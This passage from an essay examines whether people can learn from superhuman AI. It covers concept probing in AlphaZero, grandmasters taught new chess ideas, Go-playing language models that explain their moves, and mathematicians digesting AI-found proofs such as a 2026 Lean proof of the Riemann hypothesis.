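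The machines in the 2026 experiment produced a new strategy and demonstrated it to one generation. After that, people did all the teaching and selecting. In Go, engines continue to produce, teach and select strategies. AlphaGo introduced its version of the early 3-3 invasion, programs such as Lizzie show continuations to anyone who asks, and win rates influence which sequences players keep. Go Seigen's criticism once led players to abandon an opening, but he could judge only a few openings, while a player can now get an engine's evaluation of every move.

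The survival of machine strategies in Go is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it would be in the laboratory. Professionals who forget why a sequence works, or never knew, can check it again with an engine at home. Nobody has tried the closest equivalent to the 2026 experiment, which would be to train young players only with teachers who had learned from engines, and to see how much of the new play the students kept and could explain.

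Brinkmann and colleagues warn that AI systems trained on one another's outputs could pass on strategies opaque to humans, and that human and machine culture might then diverge. Something similar already happens in self-play, where a new version of KataGo can build on an earlier version's discovery even if no person has understood it.

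## Can a machine's knowledge be extracted and taught?

Go and chess players have learned from engines mainly by studying their moves and evaluations. Researchers have tried to learn more directly from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, by examining the numbers inside its neural network. Engines don't explain their moves, but this need not be a permanent obstacle if researchers can find ideas in the network that are new to people and teach those ideas to them.

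### Reading human concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network passes a chess position through about 20 layers, each of which turns one long list of unlabeled numbers into another. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) tested whether familiar chess concepts could be read from these numbers, even though AlphaZero was trained without any human games.

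Their tool was a probe, a simple formula that estimates a concept from the numbers in one layer. If a position produces the numbers $z_1$ to $z_n$, the estimate is

$$\hat{c} = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_n z_n + b$$

The researchers took each concept's true value from the engine Stockfish 8 or from short programs of their own, such as one that checks whether a player still has both bishops. They found the weights $w$ by fitting the formula to up to 100,000 positions from human games, without changing AlphaZero's network, and then tested the formula on 30,000 other positions. A probe has to be simple because a complicated one might compute the concept itself. If a simple weighted sum predicts the concept well, the network must already have done most of the computation.

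For comparison, the researchers trained probes on the raw position and on an untrained network. These probes usually did badly, so AlphaZero's training had made the concepts easier to read. For many concepts, the probes of AlphaZero did poorly until about step 32,000 of a million training steps and then improved quickly. Accuracy typically rose through the first ten layers and then levelled off or fell.

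The team also checked which concepts best predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. Material (the total value of each side's pieces) and space began to predict it after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and piece mobility became important later, gaining most of their weight from about step 32,000. The relative values of the pieces ended up close to those in chess textbooks.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, compared games between saved versions of AlphaZero before he saw these results. He thought the version from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 because it judged the value of pieces better. He thought the next version, from step 64,000, was mainly better at judging king safety. His assessment closely matches the order in which the concepts began to matter.

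A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the program uses it. For example, probes could read "imbalance" (Stockfish's score for how different combinations of pieces compare) from AlphaZero's early layers, but not from the last layer before the outputs. Imbalance also had almost no weight in the evaluation.

Probes also find only the concepts that researchers choose to test for. The levelling off after layer ten suggests that the later layers are used either to choose moves or to calculate things the researchers didn't test for. When the team instead split the network's activity into recurring patterns without using any labels, most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained.

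### Opening preferences

McGrath and colleagues also compared how AlphaZero and people choose White's first move from the 20 that chess allows. They measured variety in bits. Raising 2 to the number of bits gives an effective number of moves, calculated in the same way as opening diversity in Go.

| | Variety in bits | Effective number of first moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
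| AlphaZero after a million steps | 2.86 | 7.3 |
| People, 1400 to 1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top players, end of the 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

AlphaZero's preferences narrowed over time, while human preferences widened. Much of this contrast comes from their starting points. An untrained network rates all moves about equally, so AlphaZero's variety could only fall, while early human players nearly always advanced the king's pawn two squares. The researchers add that the human records combine many fairly expert players, whereas AlphaZero's history covers one program, including its time as a beginner.

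Separate training runs of AlphaZero also produced different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a classic chess opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. In two of four runs, the network gave one reply a probability of about 90 percent. In the other two, it gave the other reply between 86 and 89 percent. A single engine's strong preference can therefore be an accident of training. This matters for Go too, because professionals have given up many corner sequences that engines rarely choose.

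### Finding concepts that human games lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues then looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people might not have, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). The final version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, was published in PNAS in 2025.

They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that can help another player or program solve a task, and they represent it as a direction inside the network. One of the layers they used turns a position into a list $z$ of 16,384 numbers, which we can think of as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction $v$ is another list of the same length, with as many zeros as possible. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives $v \cdot z$, which measures how strongly the concept is present.

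To find such a direction without human labels, the researchers used AlphaZero's search, which picks one line of play and rejects others. They looked for a direction that satisfies

$$v \cdot z_t^{\text{chosen}} \ \ge\ v \cdot z_t^{\text{rejected}} \quad \text{at every step } t$$

Suppose a layer had only three numbers, and the chosen line led to (4, 3, 1) and the rejected line to (6, 1, 2). The direction (0, 1, −1) gives 2 for the chosen line and −1 for the rejected one, so it is a candidate for the idea behind the choice. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the chosen line should score lower than the rejected one. The researchers compared the chosen line with several rejected ones, so a direction was less likely to fit by chance, and ignored pairs that AlphaZero rated about equally.

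To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, the researchers took two versions that differed by 75 Elo points and kept only positions where the two chose different moves as best.

The search produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and some that applied to only one position. The researchers used two filters to narrow them down.

One filter tested whether another program could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20 percent of the concept's positions. It trained on some of those positions by adjusting its move probabilities toward the final version's, and the researchers tested it on the rest. In the published examples, it improved much more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The same progress through self-play alone would have taken 10,000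 to 250,000 training steps.

The other filter tested whether the concept was missing from human games. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. In the layer with 16,384 numbers, the activity from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games. They then tried to rebuild each concept from a limited set of directions, taken either from AlphaZero's games or from human games. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the closer match at every set size they tried.

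This filter compares games, which are an imperfect guide to what people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it as too risky, or rarely reach a position that calls for it. Schut and colleagues accept that parts of their concepts are already known, but argue that the combinations are new.

To teach a concept, the researchers picked positions where the concept's direction separated AlphaZero's chosen line of play from a rejected one at every step. They used a further check to remove positions that seemed unsuitable as puzzles.

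### The test with four grandmasters

The players were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried to solve the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and last stages at random and never labelled the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

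| Player | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The 2025 paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Because gains come in whole puzzles, this mix of rises and falls implies a standard error of at least about 0.3. The 95 percent confidence interval would then span at least about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles. The players probably improved, but we don't know by how much.

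It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned, because the study did not compare them with players who trained on unrelated AlphaZero positions, as it had done for the student program. They may just have learned to expect quiet, odd-looking moves in any AlphaZero puzzle. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think top players are less prone to it because they routinely search for unobvious moves, which is plausible but untested. Kramnik also knew AlphaZero's play well from the 2022 study. The researchers did not report whether the players remembered the ideas months later or used them in games.

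The players' comments give some evidence of understanding. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further up the board, tempting Black to chase it with a pawn, and then brought it back to that square. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king. In one continuation, this made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and said that White could use the advanced pawn as a target for an attack. This player solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

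However, nobody has fully put the concept into words. The researchers describe it loosely as a way of using tactics for long-term goals, and admit that it may not be clear what its examples have in common. So the players may have reached the level of adapting an idea, and could explain particular moves, without anyone being able to state the idea itself. This is some evidence that knowledge with no short explanation can still be taught.

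Some answers marked wrong in this test may reflect good judgement. In one endgame, AlphaZero chose a move that forced an immediate draw. A grandmaster called it "practically definitely a wrong move", because Black could keep playing without risk and hope that White made a mistake. A player who followed the grandmaster's reasoning would lose a point.

Other answers look like real failures to learn. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about valuing space over material. After the teaching, however, the same grandmaster rejected another move based on that idea because it let Black try to keep an extra pawn.

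### Models that explain moves in words

The puzzles avoided having to put AlphaZero's ideas into words. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *Mixing Expert Knowledge* with LoGos, a language model that plays Go and writes out its reasoning. Researchers have built similar models for chess, as in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026).

Ma and colleagues trained an ordinary language model on KataGo's analysis of 10 million positions, rewritten as step-by-step arguments. The training data also included 100,000 human comments on Go positions, and examples of reasoning in mathematics and programming. The resulting model, LoGos, then practised by analysing a position, choosing a move and estimating the win rate. Its reward was larger when KataGo rated the move more highly and when the estimate was closer to KataGo's. The reward did not depend on whether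 the explanation was correct.

In 1,000 test positions, the larger version of LoGos chose one of KataGo's candidate moves 88.6 percent of the time. A KataGo network that imitates top human players scored 87.8 percent. The test is lenient, since even a network that imitates beginners scored 67.4 percent, but LoGos seems to play roughly as well as a strong human. It is not superhuman, and it explains its own choices rather than KataGo's, so Dharna and colleagues are too optimistic when they cite this work as a sign that superhuman models can now explain themselves.

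Amateur players graded 226 of LoGos's answers, 218 of which chose a correct move. The graders judged the explanation correct for 121 of those moves, ambiguous for 60 and wrong for 37, so about one in six correct moves came with a wrong explanation. Some mistakes were small, such as calling a point a star point when it was one intersection away from one. The vague explanations included phrases like "establishing strong positional influence", which could describe almost any opening move. One answer included stage directions in which the player waves a fan before comparing two moves.

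Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, tested whether the model's vocabulary follows what is on the board. They gave the smaller version of LoGos extra training on Go terms, win rates and commentary, then gave it 1,000 pairs of positions that differed in the location of one stone. In one position of each pair, a certain move created atari, which means it left an enemy group with a single liberty and threatened to capture it. In the other, the group had an extra liberty, so the same move did not.

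The model labelled the move correctly in both positions in only 14.6 percent of pairs. In 58.1 percent, it labelled the move atari both times.

The false label was also correlated with bad choices. In the positions without atari, KataGo gave the move an average win rate below 5 percent, compared with 49 percent for a better alternative. When the model clearly favoured one of the two moves, it favoured the bad one 91 percent of the time if it used the word atari and 50 percent of the time if it did not. The model had a clear preference in at most about a tenth of these cases, and a correlation in one model doesn't show that the label caused the choice.

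### How to tell whether a reason is real

An explanation can be false about the game, like the mistaken star point, or true about the game but unrelated to how the program chose its move. The graders of LoGos could find only the first kind of fault, because they checked the text against the board and could not see how the move was chosen. In the atari results, the model's label was wrong about the board but may still have been a fair guide to why the model favored the move.

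One way to connect a language model's commentary to a Go engine is to train the model to express the engine's judgement. In *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026), a language model learns to comment on Go positions while a small extra component uses the model's internal activity to estimate KataGo's win rate to within about 10 percentage points. In one training example, the comment is "I would prefer to be white here" and KataGo gives Black a 29.2 percent chance of winning. The comment agrees with KataGo's estimate but doesn't explain it, and many different reasons could lead to the same number.

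*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes a chess commentator that writes a paragraph when its internal signals for features such as king safety change abruptly, and a single clause about a routine move. GPT-5 wrote two or three sentences about every move. A reader would probably find commentary that varies in length more useful, but a longer comment shows only that the signals changed. The reasons it gives could still be wrong.

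Better evidence comes from changing the board, as Chen and colleagues did, or the network's activity, and checking whether the program's choice changes as the explanation predicts. When Schut and colleagues pushed AlphaZero's activity along the direction for a known human theme, such as vacating a square for another piece, the network solved more puzzles of that type. The directions that best fitted unseen examples helped most. This shows that a direction can influence moves, which a probe cannot show. They report this test only for human themes, not for the new concepts they taught the grandmasters.

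Even a successful test of this kind may capture only part of the reason for a move. AlphaZero may choose a move because of many small advantages, or because its search found that the alternative fails several moves later. Researchers could judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the engine's choices in new positions. For example, they could give one student program LoGos's explanations and another only its moves, then compare how well each predicts LoGos's next moves.

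### What the selection leaves out

The grandmaster test shows that people can probably learn some ideas that are rare or absent in human games. It doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can't learn, because the researchers deliberately chose concepts that seemed teachable. Selecting a student program removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts, and the test against human games removed 27.1 percent of the rest, which would leave about 17 of every 1,000.

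Some of the other 98 percent may have been teachable. Schut and colleagues do not report how many of the discarded concepts a student had tried and failed to learn, and some were probably familiar ideas or quirks of a single position. All 13 concepts in the grandmaster test had passed the filter, but scores rose for only 8, so passing did not guarantee that people could learn a concept. The student program had the same design as its teacher and could go over the examples many times, while the grandmasters saw four puzzles per concept.

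The method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single direction in one layer. It would miss ideas that depend on complicated interactions between many features, which may be the ideas people find hardest to learn.

A fairer test would choose concepts at random before checking whether they can be taught. Researchers would then teach them to players, with unrelated AlphaZero puzzles as a control, and record how many concepts the players learned and how long it took. The event-horizon argument predicts that if researchers repeated this with stronger and stronger engines, the share of concepts people could learn would eventually fall toward zero, however long they studied.

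## Does the evidence from Go apply to mathematics and other fields?

Go players had unusually good conditions for learning from machines, so their progress may overstate how well people in other fields will learn from AI. Mathematics is the best field for testing this, because AI systems solved several famous problems in 2026 and mathematicians are now trying to understand the proofs.

### What made Go easy to learn from

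Go has fixed, fully known rules and a clear result. Dean (2026) argues in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the only technical problem with Go is its size. A game of about 150 moves, with about 250 choices at each, has a tree of roughly $10^{360}$ positions.

People benefit from the same simplicity. A player can get an engine's estimate of a move in seconds. As tuesdaybornwhale points out, free superhuman engines and interactive programs for studying with them have been widely available since 2017. Players also have centuries of game records, and professionals have a financial reason to improve. Official games ban engines, so professionals gain only from what they can remember and work out alone.

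| | Go | Mathematics | Medicine and public policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Fixed and known | Fixed and known | Partly unknown, and they change |
| Feedback | An estimate for any move in seconds | Near certainty about a complete formal proof, often within a day | Often slow and heavily affected by chance |
| Tools | Free superhuman engines | Free proof checkers, but the strongest AI models cost money or are private | No general way to check a machine's advice |
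| Records | Every move of many thousands of games | Published proofs, but few failed attempts | Incomplete and often private |
| Reward for unaided skill | High, because official games exclude engines | Lower, because researchers may use AI | Usually low |

Slow feedback is the most serious handicap. Suppose an AI system proposes a treatment that raises the success rate from 50 to 52 percent. A standard trial would need about 9,800 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. In a field like medicine, people may struggle to reach even the least demanding level of understanding, which is seeing that a machine's strategy works.

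Other tasks have feedback as good as Go's but give people less reason to learn. Dean lists uses of AlphaGo's methods outside games, including some that improved video compression at YouTube by about 4 percent and tasks such as chip layout and sorting by 5 to 30 percent. Engineers can measure these gains directly and use the results without understanding them, since they don't have to compress video unaided.

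### What a proof checker certifies

In mathematics, the nearest equivalent of a Go engine's win rate comes from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates Lean to 2013 and explains that it spares mathematicians much of the work of checking proofs by hand. A person or an AI system writes out each step, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or earlier results.

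Neither a win rate nor Lean's acceptance of a proof explains why something works. Lean's acceptance is about as certain as anything in mathematics, though, while a win rate is only an estimate. An engine grades every move on a scale, including a student's bad ideas. Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, and although it can identify the step that fails, it can't show a student whether the approach was promising.

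Mathematicians have a large advantage over Go players because a formal proof contains every step of the reasoning, and a reader can inspect any of them. A machine's proof is therefore hard to understand when it is long or poorly organised, or when it uses mathematics the reader does not know.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) lists a quick succession of AI results: a model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, ten further advances in August, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow in September, and OpenAI's release of more than 700 solutions to other open problems in October.

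The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function, the zeta function, have real part ½. In terms of primes, if $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$ and $\mathrm{Li}(x)$ is a standard smooth estimate of that number, the hypothesis is equivalent to

$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{Li}(x)| \le C\sqrt{x}\,\log x$$

for some constant $C$ and all large enough $x$. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

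On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model, Claude. It also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. Alpöge published a four-page announcement and 17 million lines of Lean, but no full account for human readers. He had not yet mastered much of the mathematics involved.

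Checking took about a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 files had compiled by the afternoon of the release. That evening, a separately written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems.)

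KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reports that the communities applied four criteria the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had written down nine days earlier. The formal statement has to express the real conjecture, and the code has to compile, prove that exact statement, and be accepted by proof checkers. The first criterion needs human judgement, because Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. In this case, experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, so Alpöge could not have adjusted it to suit the proof.

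KIberblick also reported that nobody had yet understood the proof. The communities did not claim to have understood it either, and looked forward to work explaining its new ideas.

A referee who works through a proof usually comes to understand it. People lose that understanding when machines do all the checking, because Lean can certify a proof that no one has understood. On the day of the release, Ravi Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted a proposed proof of the generalized hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had produced without using AI. Brian Conrad, an expert whose judgement Vakil trusts, had been working through it for months and had given extensive feedback. The plan had been to spend a year polishing the text at Stanford. The draft still needed more checking, so it was far less certain than Alpöge's proof.

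### How far have people understood it?

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. This compact edition has about 76,000 lines, according to Rubinstein (2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. He checked it and the original, and both passed.

At ten seconds a line for eight hours a day, reading the original proof would take 16 years, while the compact edition would take less than a month, so most of the original's length was not essential to the argument. This is evidence against judging how hard a proof's ideas are from the first version a machine produces.

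However, shortening a proof is different from explaining it. Sernau's team also posted an edition meant to be easier to read, which is about four times as long as the compact one. Claude helped write both, so the shorter proofs don't show how much any person understands.

Attempts to explain the argument to people also began at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into 14 components. One of its main ideas involves the quantity

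$$G(y) = \sum_{n \le y} \Lambda(n)\left(\frac{y}{n} - 1\right) - y\log y + (1+\gamma)\,y$$

Here $\Lambda(n)$ is $\log p$ if $n$ is a power of a prime $p$ and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is about 0.577. The sum depends on the primes up to $y$, and the other terms remove its smooth trend, so $G$ measures how irregularly the primes are spread.

A zero with real part greater than ½ would make $G$ swing by much more than $\sqrt{y}$. The hard part of the proof shows that certain combinations of sums like $G$ rise no higher than roughly $\sqrt{y}$ for all $y$ from $Y$ to $Y^{3/2}$, where $Y$ can be chosen as large as we like. This rules out zeros to the right of the line, and a known symmetry then rules out zeros to the left.

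The last two steps use well-understood mathematics. The hard part relies on chains of about $\sqrt{y}$ constructions called theta lifts, and on advanced tools from several areas of number theory. Rubinstein began writing a guide to the argument for the zeta function with help from three AI systems, and it grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 a day later. The guide works through the simplest case in full, but it reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. A reader can follow why the inequality would settle the Riemann hypothesis but still has to rely on Lean's check that the inequality is true.

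Within nine days of the release, *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) extended the method to many number systems beyond the ordinary fractions. Axiom Math develops AI for mathematics, and it is unclear how much of the work people did. If they had done it alone, the extension would be strong evidence that people could adapt the proof's ideas. Mathematicians have long taken quick extensions of a theorem as a sign that people understand its proof, but that sign is much less reliable now that an AI system can produce the extension.

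### A machine's algorithm that people could explain

In October, the computer scientists Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which presents, in a form that others could follow, an algorithm that Claude had discovered for two basic problems. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of $n$ numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of $n$ points, and the textbook method takes about $n^3$ steps. Two standard hypotheses held that no algorithm could lower these exponents, but the new one lowers them to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

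The practical gain is negligible. For a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 reduces the step count by less than 2 percent, and the algorithm's enormous fixed overhead would outweigh that reduction. For now, the algorithm is valuable for what people can learn from it.

Researchers had already shown that both problems can be turned into a question about triangles in a network, which is equivalent to computing selected entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. Suppose the tables measure $N \times D$ and $D \times N$, with $D$ far smaller than $N$, and we need only $N^2/\sqrt{D}$ of the product's $N^2$ entries. Computing those entries one at a time takes about $N^2\sqrt{D}$ operations, and computing the whole product by a fast method takes slightly more than $N^2$. The new algorithm takes about $N^2/D^{0.063}$, which is less than one operation per entry of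 the full product.

Fast methods repeatedly split the job into smaller multiplications, which form a tree with single multiplications at its tips. The new algorithm skips any branch that contributes to none of the entries we need. It uses an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, in which each entry has only one tip to itself and shares all its others with many entries. Skipping branches would save little if each entry depended on many tips of its own.

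Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. Once they had Claude's algorithm, they worked to understand, simplify and strengthen it. They left out slightly faster versions that were much more complicated, and wrote the main section so that a nonexpert could follow it.

They also used the algorithm to speed up dozens of related problems and explained why it probably won't work for some others, such as finding four numbers that add up to zero. They had help from Claude, but this is still some of the best evidence in any field that people can adapt a machine's idea, explain it and judge its limits.

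### Why was one easier to digest?

The experts were already close to the shortest-paths algorithm. They knew the reductions and had tried much the same plan, but they mainly lacked the right identity and the argument that made it work. The Riemann proof combines advanced tools from several areas, and few people are expert in all of them.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams could also settle for a weaker but simpler result, because any exponent clearly below 2 refutes the 3SUM hypothesis. Someone explaining the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has less freedom, since a weaker bound would not rule out zeros off the critical line. Rubinstein instead simplifies the proof by explaining it only for the zeta function.

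There is a similar contrast in Go, where professionals found local benefits easier to explain than benefits spread over the whole board.

We can't tell from two cases which of these differences mattered most, and the publication dates make the contrast look larger than it is. Alman and Vassilevska Williams published after they had understood the algorithm, while Alpöge released the Riemann proof before anyone fully understood it. By early December, mathematicians had been studying the proof for only two weeks.

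### Does a checked proof count as understanding?

A proof that nobody follows can still be useful. Mathematicians had proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and all of these now hold without that assumption. Long before 2026, mathematicians had also accepted proofs that no one had checked entirely by hand. The 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem relied on a computer to examine more than a thousand cases.

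In terms of the five levels of understanding, a checked proof guarantees only that people can see that the argument works. Many mathematicians want more. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) begins with the late mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. In *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, Brune and van Erven (2026) think that people must remain responsible for understanding a result and standing behind its correctness, whatever part AI plays in finding or checking it.

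Braverman (2026) argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that the usual question, "What will happen to mathematics?", treats mathematicians as spectators, when they should decide what they want to happen. Scott Aaronson, who hosted the essay on his blog, describes its theme as people imposing their will about which mathematics is interesting. Mathematicians could then choose a few important proofs to study when there are too many to follow, but they would need to understand a good deal of the new mathematics to choose well.

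### Who will do the explaining?

Brandenberger and colleagues call the work between formally checking a proof and the community deeply understanding it "proof digestion". It includes giving talks and writing surveys and textbooks. Go professionals do similar work because it helps them win, but mathematicians have weaker incentives to do it. Bessis recalls announcing his best theorem on a conference slide without writing out the proof, and later realising that he had "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up". AI companies that announce hundreds of solved problems could have the same effect on a much larger scale.

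The people who might do this work are also unsure whether to stay. Brandenberger and colleagues surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs, mostly in mathematics, in September and early October 2026. Of those who answered the question, 69.9 percent said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics. The survey spread through colleagues and group chats, and its organisers warn against treating it as rigorous data. Almost all the answers came before OpenAI's October release, and all came before the Riemann proof.

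Some respondents expected explaining to become the main human role, and one thought specialising in teaching might make jobs more secure. Another had written papers that were essentially write-ups of proofs discovered by AI. This person called the results nice and useful for a CV, but was "not proud of them".

Cost is another obstacle that Go players don't face. Of the respondents who described how they paid for AI subscriptions, 62 percent used their own money. Unequal access to computing power was also one of the most widely shared worries across the camps.

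Mathematicians therefore have better evidence than Go players that a machine's solution is correct, and they can inspect the reasons why, but they have less motive to learn from them. A proof checker helps most with one of the conditions for lasting adoption found in the laboratory experiments, recognising that the machine's solution works. It doesn't make the solution easier to learn or pass on.

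### Comparing the speeds

In the almost four years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Go professionals closed about half of the gap to a fixed engine, and only in the opening. AI systems are improving much faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

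At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year and a thousandfold in three. If people needed three years to absorb each advance, they would always be studying ideas from machines that were far out of date. That is a good reason to expect a lag, and to doubt that people could keep up in other fields if they learned as slowly as they did in Go.

The comparison can't show that anything is permanently beyond human understanding. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and a time horizon measures how long people need to do a task, which can be very different from how long they need to understand the solution. For example, researchers had tried for decades to solve 3SUM substantially faster, yet the main section on the new algorithm is meant for nonexperts.

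The figure for Go also includes the wait for usable engines, and it is an average over many players. Two experts can understand an algorithm long before most of their colleagues do. A fair comparison with Go would measure how soon ordinary number theorists can use the ideas in the Riemann proof. AI tools can also speed up learning, as when Rubinstein produced a long but incomplete guide within a day of the announcement.

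The comparison of speeds reveals a weakness in the earlier model of lags and ceilings. That model assumes people close a fixed share of the gap each year, so they learn more ideas each year as machines improve. It may be more realistic to assume that people can digest only a fixed number of proofs a year. Suppose mathematicians digest 1,000 machine proofs a year, while machines produce 1,000 in the first year and twice as many each year after that. After five years, machines will have produced 31,000 proofs and people will have digested 5,000. Clearing the backlog would take another 26 years, even if machines produced no new proofs and people were able to understand all the existing ones.

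But the backlog is probably smaller than a count of proofs suggests. Dozens of the results that Alman and Vassilevska Williams list follow from one new algorithm and known reductions, so someone who understands the algorithm doesn't have to study each result from scratch.
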